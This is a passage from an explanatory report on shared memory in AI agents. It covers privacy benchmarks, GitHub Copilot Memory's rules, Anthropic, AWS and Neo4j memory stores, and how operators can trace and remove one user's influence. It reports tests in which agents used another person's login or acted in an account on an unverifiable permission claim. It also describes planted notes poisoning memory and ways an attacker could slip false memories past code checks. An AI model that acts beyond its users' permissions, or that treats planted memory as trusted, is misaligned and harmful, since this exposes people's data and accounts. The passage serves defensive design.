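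Gupta and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with strict instructions to protect privacy. Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed, depending on the model and the arrangement of agents. These rates include more than harmful disclosures. A run failed if it included anything inappropriate, gave information to the wrong user or missed a fact that the decision needed. Runs in which one agent served everyone failed automatically, because the benchmark assumed that all of that agent's users could see everything.

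In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol had access to all the information and had to gather what was relevant to the decision. It wrongly included only 0.2% of unrelated personal details, but 35.7% of private details attached to useful facts and 42.9% of the items that looked relevant but should not have influenced the decision.

Alice's waiver is this last kind of item for Bob's agent, because it concerns refunds and looks useful. PiSAs counted such an item when the agent listed it among the facts for the decision, even if the final choice did not change. Some of the benchmark's labels are also debatable. Human reviewers agreed with 86.5% of the labels for what was appropriate and 80.6% of those for who could know it.

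Adding memory moved many of the mistakes from messages to memory. Gupta and colleagues gave each agent a private store and access to a shared one, with instructions for the shared store that included "If in doubt, leave it out." The agents gathered more of the facts they needed, and the amount of inappropriate information in their messages fell. But the share of restricted information that reached the wrong user's agents or memory rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strict the instructions were.

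The agents in these tests did not see the benchmark's labels. In a separate test on assigning work, the researchers attached a privacy cue to each item and removed private details from the useful facts. Violations fell substantially, but someone had to know in advance what was appropriate. The equivalent for the refund note would be to label the waiver "customers cannot waive this check", not just "from Alice".

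Telling the model the rules is not always enough. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark of memory shared by people in hospitals, offices, schools and households, gives the model the current user's identity and the relevant access policy. No method it tested did well at answering legitimate questions, withholding restricted information and forgetting what users had asked to have deleted, all at once. Most of these failures concern disclosure, but the waiver would also require the model to apply a policy correctly to a particular person and request.

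### Why access control comes first

So and colleagues treat naming owners as "a second layer behind access control", and their formula shows why. If the software divides the store by user and Alice's login never reaches Bob's agent, Pr[E] is zero, and so is the risk of harm from that login, whichever model Bob's agent uses. A label leaves Pr[E] unchanged and reduces Pr[B | E] by an amount that depends on the model and the wording.

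Labels can also be wrong. When every login wrongly named the current user as its owner, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19, even with the sentence format that had otherwise been effective. When records began with the false name, DeepSeek did so in 32 runs and Sonnet in 30, about as often as when no owner was named. The system should therefore take the owner's name from the authenticated session in which it stored the memory. A language model that tried to recover missing names identified the owner of 69% of notes, but of none where the usernames were phone numbers.

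Even with the correct name, an agent can go wrong if it believes a false claim about permission. In a test by So and colleagues, a sentence added to the prompt had the user claim permission to manage the named owner's account. The agents had no way to verify the claim, yet DeepSeek acted in that account in 9 of 10 runs and Sonnet in 8. Without the sentence, neither did. The name identified the login's owner but did not establish whether the current user was allowed to use it.

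Checks outside memory can prevent some of these mistakes. So and colleagues also tested a shared memory in a simulated online shop whose rules required the agent to verify a customer's identity before acting. The notes in that memory often included another customer's record, but agents accessed other customers' data no more often than they did without memory.

Access control needs testing too. AAIF describes a study by Margalit and colleagues of a live memory service with many tenants. The service kept tenants apart, but one way of requesting a memory by its identifier bypassed a narrower restriction within a tenant. The researchers found the fault only by testing the running service.

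Labels are most useful for memories that the operator wants to share. Bob's agent never needs Alice's password, so the software can withhold it. The agent may need her advice about order numbers, and a label lets it present this as another customer's experience and follow the company's own guide if the two disagree. The operator has to record each memory's owner reliably even if the model never sees the name, because the software needs that record to decide what to withhold.

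## How do operators limit where memory travels?

An operator that lets an agent keep notes has to decide whose sessions may add notes, whose sessions may read them, what the notes may contain, which tasks may use them, how long they last, and who may inspect and delete them. It can make each of these decisions separately. A company that hosts an agent for many customers might let any customer's conversation produce a suggested note, but let only its own staff add that note to the memory used for all customers.

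Labels limit where memory travels only if the model follows them, so operators mostly enforce such limits with software. GitHub has published its decision on each of these points for Copilot Memory, a widely available product.

### GitHub Copilot Memory

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a shared folder with a history of every change. GitHub hosts repositories and sells Copilot, a group of agents that write and review the code in them. Contributors with write access can change the code directly. Anyone else has to propose a change, called a pull request, and a contributor with write access decides whether to merge it.

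Copilot Memory stores facts about repositories, such as how a project names its log files, and preferences of individual users, such as short commit messages. The table shows GitHub's published rules for each.

| Decision | Repository facts | Personal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions may create one | Users with write access to the repository | The user who holds the preference |
| Whose sessions may read it | Anyone with Copilot Memory in that repository | That user's only |
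| Content | Coding conventions, design decisions, build commands, project rules | How the user likes to work with Copilot |
| Tasks | Work on the same repository | The user's work in any repository, except code review |
| Check before use | The agent compares the fact with the code it cites | The agent judges whether the preference still applies |
| Expiry | After 28 days without use | After 28 days without use |
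| Who may delete it | The repository's administrators | The user and, on organisational plans, administrators |

On organisational plans, Copilot preferences belong to the billing entity, the organisation that supplies the user's licence. Copilot stores each preference under the billing entity active at the time and retrieves it only while that entity is active. A developer who changes employers therefore starts again without saved preferences, and the old employer can still export or delete the ones it holds. This ownership gives the employer control of the record, but a stored preference, such as one for short commit messages, still expresses the developer's wishes rather than the employer's.

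GitHub's description of the system's design gives an example of a repository fact passing from one developer to another. While reviewing an experienced developer's pull request, an agent notices that the same version number changes in three files. It stores the fact that the three must match, along with the location of each line and why this matters. When a later session starts in that repository, the software puts the most recent facts into the prompt and tells the agent to check the cited lines before using a fact. If a newer developer updates only one of the files, the agent can point out the other two.

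When an agent checks a stored fact against the code and confirms it, the agent may store the fact again, which renews its date. If the code contradicts the fact, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. The 28-day limit therefore removes unused facts, but a fact in regular use can last indefinitely.

The rule on write access applies to the person who set the agent to work, regardless of who wrote the text it read. A contributor with write access might ask Copilot to review a stranger's pull request, and the agent could store something it learned from the stranger. GitHub acknowledges that facts can come from unmerged pull requests, and relies on the code check to keep them from affecting later work. Under an authority cap, a fact learned from the stranger would carry only the stranger's authority.

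### GitHub's own trials

GitHub tested the system by giving some developers agents with memory and others agents without it. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Feedback on the code-review agent was positive 77% of the time with memory and 75% without. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.00001).

These are the only results in this field from such a widely used product, but GitHub ran the trials on its own system and did not publish the number of developers or pull requests. It also compared memory with no memory, so some of the seven points may have come from agents remembering what the same developer had done the week before. To know what sharing adds, an operator needs to compare shared lessons with lessons from the user's own work, as Hu and colleagues did.

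In another test, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or non-existent lines. The agents noticed the contradictions in every case and corrected the memories. This is encouraging, but these were the easiest false memories for a code check to catch. A more careful attacker would cite a real line that seemed to support the claim, or make a claim that no line of code could contradict.

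The check also depends on the model, because the agent is prompted to look up the citations and then judges whether they support the fact. Restricting a fact to one repository requires no such judgement, because the software can block access to it from anywhere else.

### What code can confirm

Checking the code works for conventions because they exist in the code. If a memory records that log files have names like "app-20260105.log", the agent can read the line that creates the name. It doesn't matter much who pointed out the pattern, since anyone with access to the repository can confirm it.

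A permission is harder to check against the repository. Suppose an agent has a memory that small changes to the payment code do not need a security review. It could find the code, and perhaps twenty small changes with no review recorded on GitHub, but that would show only what people did, not whether anyone had allowed it. The reviews might have taken place elsewhere, or twenty developers might have broken a rule requiring them.

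The code can even confirm an agent's own mistake. If the hosting company's agent turned Alice's waiver into a refund script that had no manager check, a later agent could cite that script as proof that refunds do not need one.

A permission can legitimately pass the check if someone entitled to grant it has stated it in a document in the repository. The authority then comes from the document, not from the memory that cites it. The documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, advises teams to keep reviewed requirements in project documentation or custom instructions, where every change goes through the team's normal review. When a note in the editor's local memory files is useful, the documentation suggests checking it against the code, moving it to the appropriate document, getting the change reviewed, and then deleting the original. In this way the operator adopts the rule and keeps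 a record of who approved it.

### How Copilot Memory changed during 2026

Copilot Memory began as an optional feature that stored only repository facts. In March it became the default for individual subscribers (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). It later began storing personal preferences too, and this became available to organisations in June (GitHub, *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise*, 2026). Organisations have to switch memory on, but those that had already done so for repository facts got preferences automatically.

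GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) announced two other controls in May. When an agent asks permission to store something, the request now states whether all contributors or only the user will see it. Administrators can also turn memory off for a single repository, which stops agents from reading or storing facts there but does not delete the existing ones.

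By November, as in June, facts required write access, stayed within their repository and expired after 28 days without use. Copilot Memory was also on by default in VS Code. Agents there can vote for a memory they have verified and against an outdated one. If a user asks the agent to forget something, the agent only votes against that memory, and the user has to open GitHub's settings to delete it.

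An experimental option in VS Code relaxes these limits considerably by storing repository memories in a file alongside the code, where neither the user's cloud-memory settings nor the organisation's policies on GitHub apply. Agents can include the file when they save changes to the project, so its contents may end up wherever someone copies the repository. However, reviewers can see changes to the file in the same way as changes to code.

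### Separate stores and namespaces

Copilot's memory boundaries follow the repository, which already has contributors, owners and access rules. A support agent has no equivalent, so its operator has to decide where memory can be reused.

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes one way to limit where memory travels, for companies that build agents on Anthropic's Managed Agents service. Memory is kept in stores, which are collections of text documents. A company can attach up to eight stores when a session starts and cannot change the selection afterwards. It can also make any store read-only for that session. The file system then rejects every attempt to write to that store, so no customer can alter its contents by persuading the agent to change them.

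The hosting company could attach its refund guide to every session as a read-only store and give each customer a separate store that the agent may change. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests a similar division between an organisation's store and its users' stores. The agent reads these stores with its ordinary file tools, so it receives each note as the result of a tool call. Only a short description of each store and any guidance the company has written for using it go into the standing instructions.

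Agents can write to a store by default, so a company that overlooks the read-only setting leaves the store open to changes. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warned that planted text could enter a store this way and that "later sessions then read that content as trusted memory". It listed users' own prompts, web pages and tool output among the possible sources. Even without an attack, Alice's waiver could reach Bob if all of the hosting company's customers shared one writable store, because Anthropic syncs a store across the sessions that use it.

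Read-only access applies to a whole store rather than to individual notes. If a session can read one customer's store and write to a shared one, file permissions will not prevent the agent from copying that customer's preferences into the shared one. The safest arrangement is to give each customer's sessions no write access to anything that other customers' sessions read.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives similar advice in AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*. It recommends dividing memory by session, user, tenant, agent or group, whichever boundaries matter for the work, and making access across them an exception that someone has to grant. AWS's memory service does this with namespaces, which resemble folder paths. In the path

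> /support-agent/{actorId}/preferences

the software replaces the part in braces with the current user's identifier, so Alice and Bob get different folders. AWS has no objection to a shared folder for product knowledge, provided that the operator created it deliberately and authorised particular agents to use it.

An access policy is a second barrier that limits which folders an agent's account can open. If the agent constructs the wrong path, the policy can still refuse the request. But the policy may not separate Alice from Bob. When one support agent serves every customer through a single account, that account needs access to all their folders. Keeping customers separate then depends on the software filling in the right user, unless the hosting company gives each tenant its own account or writes a policy that also checks which user the session is serving.

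AWS also recommends signing sensitive records. When the software stores a note, it uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, and it recomputes the code when it retrieves the note. If the codes differ, someone altered the text in between. A signature would not help with the refund note, which already contained the waiver when the agent stored it.

### Access that changes over time

Rezazadeh and colleagues tackle the problem of permissions that change after the agent has stored a memory. Their system, Collaborative Memory, represents permissions as two graphs. If *U*, *A* and *R* are the sets of users, agents and resources, then at time *t*

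G_UA(*t*) ⊆ *U* × *A* and G_AR(*t*) ⊆ *A* × *R*.

One graph links each user to the agents they may call, and another links each agent to the resources it may use. The read rule checks both graphs at every request, so someone who loses access to an agent also loses every shared memory that agent helped produce.

When an agent answers a question, a language model writes separate versions of what the agent learned for the user's private memory and for shared memory. The shared version is meant to contain generally applicable knowledge, but the instructions for writing it do not mention whether the user was entitled to decide anything.

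In one experiment, five simulated users asked six specialist agents 2,556 questions about news articles. When half of the questions were common to all users, agents with shared memory called their databases up to 61% less often than agents with separate memories, with similar accuracy.

In another experiment, Rezazadeh and colleagues varied access to five scientific databases, gradually granting users permission to call more agents and then withdrawing it. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and according to the call records, users reached only the agents and resources that the graphs allowed. The tests used moderate numbers of simulated users. Rezazadeh and colleagues warn that the system's language models could still occasionally breach its policies.

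### Labels that do not restrict access

Neo4j makes a database that stores records and the links between them, along with software that uses it as agent memory. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing* explains that a session identifier organises records but does not stop another caller with access to the same database from reading them. An operator that has only labelled its records may therefore think it has divided memory between users when it has not. The boundary is the database or, in Neo4j's hosted service, the workspace.

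The difference matters when an agent searches by meaning. With a direct connection to the database, the message search function accepts a session identifier but ignores it, so a developer who searches Alice's session for messages like "refund" could get Bob's as well. Removing Bob's messages from the results afterwards is not a reliable fix. If nine of the ten messages returned are from other sessions, Alice's agent sees only one of hers, even if several more were just below the cut-off.

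User identifiers have similar gaps. Neo4j's *Associate memory with users and select scoped reads* describes a multi-tenant setting that requires a user identifier for certain writes but does not restrict all reads to that user. One function returns the preferences linked to a given user, but another searches preferences by meaning without automatically filtering by user.

By default, the software also looks for duplicate preferences and may link several users to a single record. If Alice and Bob both want concise answers, they may share one entry. Sharing it leaks no text, since both wanted the same thing, but replacing it when Alice changes her mind would also change Bob's stored preference and how the agent treats him.

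Neo4j recommends separate databases for tenants who need isolation. For any search that is supposed to filter by session, it recommends testing with records from another session that match the query very closely. Records on unrelated subjects will not appear in the results even if the filter is missing, so a test that uses them will not detect the problem.

### Merging memory across sessions

Even well-separated memory stores can mix if a later process combines them. Anthropic offers such a process, called dreaming. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that a dream takes an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. A language model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries, adds patterns it finds in the transcripts, and writes the result to a new store. The original store is unchanged, so the operator can review the new one and discard it if necessary.

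The company selects the sessions, and the procedure doesn't require them to come from one user. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) advertises benefits that include finding workflows that several agents arrive at and "preferences shared across a team". This is useful for lessons like the one about order numbers, because a pattern may be visible only across many sessions. But if most customers in a set of forty conversations dislike the manager check, a dream over those conversations might record skipping it as the usual practice.

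Companies can let dreams update memory automatically or review the changes first. When memory serves more than one customer, that review is the only step in this process where someone with the authority to decide on a permission could notice one among the lessons. Instructions can guide what a dream focuses on, but they can't replace the review. According to Anthropic, the process generally doesn't carry out instructions to change particular sentences, so staff have to make those corrections in the finished store.

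### Removing what a user taught the agent

A user's connection with an agent can end in several ways, and each calls for a different response. If Alice leaves her job, her permissions and preferences should stop applying, but the operator has no reason to discard the advice about order numbers. If she withdraws consent to the use of her conversations, the operator may have to remove even accurate lessons that came from them. If the operator discovers that she planted false notes, it has to suspect everything she influenced, including notes the agent wrote while serving other people.

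Existing products handle the first of these cases best. When a user's active billing entity changes, Copilot stops using the old preferences in that user's sessions. Similarly, a company using Anthropic's memory stores can stop attaching a departed customer's store. Neither step deletes the stored data, and neither does turning off Copilot's memory, so users who do that have to delete their preferences separately.

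Repository facts are harder to withdraw. GitHub checks for write access when an agent creates a fact, but its published rules do not provide for removing the fact if the contributor later loses that access. Administrators can delete facts they consider misleading, which removes them for everybody. To remove only a hostile contributor's facts, they would need to know who contributed each one. GitHub's published example of a stored fact includes a subject, the fact, citations and a reason, but no contributor. The audit events described in GitHub's *Managing Copilot Memory for an organization or enterprise* cover exports, deletions and user opt-outs, but not the creation of facts.

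Collaborative Memory records each entry's contributor, so the operator can find everything that came directly from Alice's sessions. But removing Alice from the access graphs would only stop her from reading. Bob could still retrieve her entries, because the read rule checks his access and his agent's, not hers.

Entries that build on Alice's are harder still to find. Suppose Bob's agent reads Alice's note and then stores a refund procedure based on it. The record names Bob as the contributor and lists the agents and resources, but not the memories the agent read. Deleting all of Alice's entries would leave the procedure in place, just as deleting the harmful skills in Shang and colleagues' experiment left the skills derived from them.

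Dreaming creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. The record of each dream lists the store and sessions it used, so a company can find every dream that used one of Alice's sessions. But the record does not link each sentence of the result to the session it came from. If one of 100 sessions was hers, the cleanest remedy is to run the dream again with the original store and the other 99 sessions.

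That only works if the original store was free of Alice's influence. Suppose the hosting company runs a dream every night on 40 sessions and starts each one from the previous night's result. If it discovers after 30 nights that Alice was hostile from the beginning, all 30 results may contain something of hers. The company would have to go back to the store from before her first session and reprocess up to 1,200 transcripts. With a limit of 100 sessions per dream, reprocessing all 1,200 would take at least 12 dreams. The company could do this only if it had kept the old store and all the transcripts.

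To remove one person's influence reliably, an operator would need these records for every note:

- the session that produced it and the authenticated user of that session
- the other notes and documents in the agent's context when it wrote the note
- any process that later merged or rewrote the note, and the text before the change
- every store, tenant or deployment that received a copy.

The operator can then trace every note that descends from Alice's sessions, meaning any note written with one of hers, or a descendant of hers, in view. Deleting all of these, however, may remove far too much. Suppose 1% of notes come from Alice, and the agent writes each new note with five random older notes in view. About 5% of the new notes will have had at least one of hers in view (1 − 0.99⁵). If the agent repeats the process using only the new notes, the share descended from hers rises to 22%, and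 after a third round it is 72% (1 − 0.99¹²⁵). Most of those notes would not have been influenced by Alice's, but the operator could not tell which from the records alone.

It makes more sense to withhold the descendants from use and check them again. When the company removes memories because of hostility, it can restore facts and procedures that pass a new test and record the test as their source. A code check like GitHub's suits this well, because it compares a convention with the code regardless of who reported the convention. Permissions that trace back only to Alice should not return unless someone entitled to grant them does so.

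Old versions of a memory help investigators, but keeping them can conflict with a request for deletion. AWS's service marks outdated records as invalid and keeps them, so investigators can reconstruct the agent's memory as it stood at any time. This also leaves the text in place after a customer has withdrawn consent. Anthropic's stores let a company erase a version's content while keeping the record of who changed what and when. If the version is the current one, the company first has to replace or delete the note. Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, so a company has to export any it might need to investigate older problems.

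### Moving memory to another tenant or deployment

Once memory is exported, the original operator's rules no longer apply to the copy. Anthropic's memory stores are files that a company can download and load elsewhere, and GitHub lets administrators export their users' preferences. If the hosting company sent its agent's memory to the furniture shop, nothing would require the shop's software to enforce the hosting company's access rules or expiry dates.

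Since the hosting company has no authority over the shop's agent, the shop should treat the import as if an outsider had just written all of it. The shop's staff or software could then test the facts and procedures against its own systems and adopt the ones that work there. The people whose preferences were imported would need to confirm them, and the shop would need to decide again which permissions to grant.

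A note's original source and date are still worth keeping because they let the shop judge how reliable the note is and let the hosting company tell the shop if it turns out to be false. But the hosting company can only ask the shop to delete its copy, so an operator that may want to withdraw a lesson should consider this before exporting it.

The same treatment applies when a lesson moves between tenants of one operator. If a lesson from Alice's firm would help Bob's, the hosting company can check it and publish it in its own shared store, where a single deletion will remove it for both firms. The agent should not copy the lesson directly from one tenant's store to the other's.

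### Settings for the refund agent

The table applies these designs to each kind of content the hosting company's support agent handles. It uses Copilot's 28-day limit for shared facts and procedures, though GitHub has not published evidence that this limit is better than another.

| Content | Who may write it | Who may read it | Authority | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts**, such as the billing date | Any session may suggest one; company staff or software adds it to shared memory after checking it | All customers' sessions, if it reveals nothing private | None; the agent uses it as information | When the source changes, or after 28 days without a successful check |
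| **Preferences**, such as refunds as bill credit | Only the customer's own sessions, from what the customer said | Only that customer's sessions | The customer's, for choices the customer may make | When the customer changes it or leaves |
| **Procedures**, such as asking for the order number first | Any session may suggest one; staff add it after testing it and checking that it omits no required step | All customers' sessions in this deployment | None of its own; it must stay within what the agent may already do | When the tool or policy changes, or after 28 days without a successful check |
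| **Permissions**, such as a waiver of the manager check | The company for its own rules; a customer, or the customer's firm, for their own affairs | Only sessions that the permission covers, and the tools that enforce it | That of whoever granted it, within the limits they set | On the date in the grant, or when the grantor withdraws it; use does not renew it |

Expiry works differently for permissions because using a permission does not show that the person who gave it still agrees. A waiver that the agent relied on every day would never lapse under Copilot's rule. For facts and procedures, the 28 days run from the last successful check, not the last use, so an error does not persist just because the agent keeps repeating it.

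With stores like Anthropic's, each customer session would need four stores, out of a maximum of eight. Three would be read-only: the company's policies, the shared lessons, and the decisions made by the customer's firm, such as giving Alice authority over its server. The session could write only to the fourth, the customer's own store. A dream could draft new shared lessons from past sessions, but staff would review the draft before any customer's session could read it. Bob might therefore get a useful lesson a few days late, and the company would have to pay the reviewers.

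Alice's refund note would be split into three parts instead of entering shared memory as one sentence. The agent could suggest "Refunds need the order number first". Staff would confirm this on the refund tool and publish it as a procedure, citing the test and its date as the source. "It is too slow" would go to the people responsible for the refund process as a complaint, and the waiver would go to them as a request to change the policy.

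The reviewers might still miss a waiver that shows up in a script only as a missing step, so the refund tool should also enforce the manager check. When Bob asks for his refund, the agent would then ask for his order number straight away, submit the request, and wait for the manager to check it.
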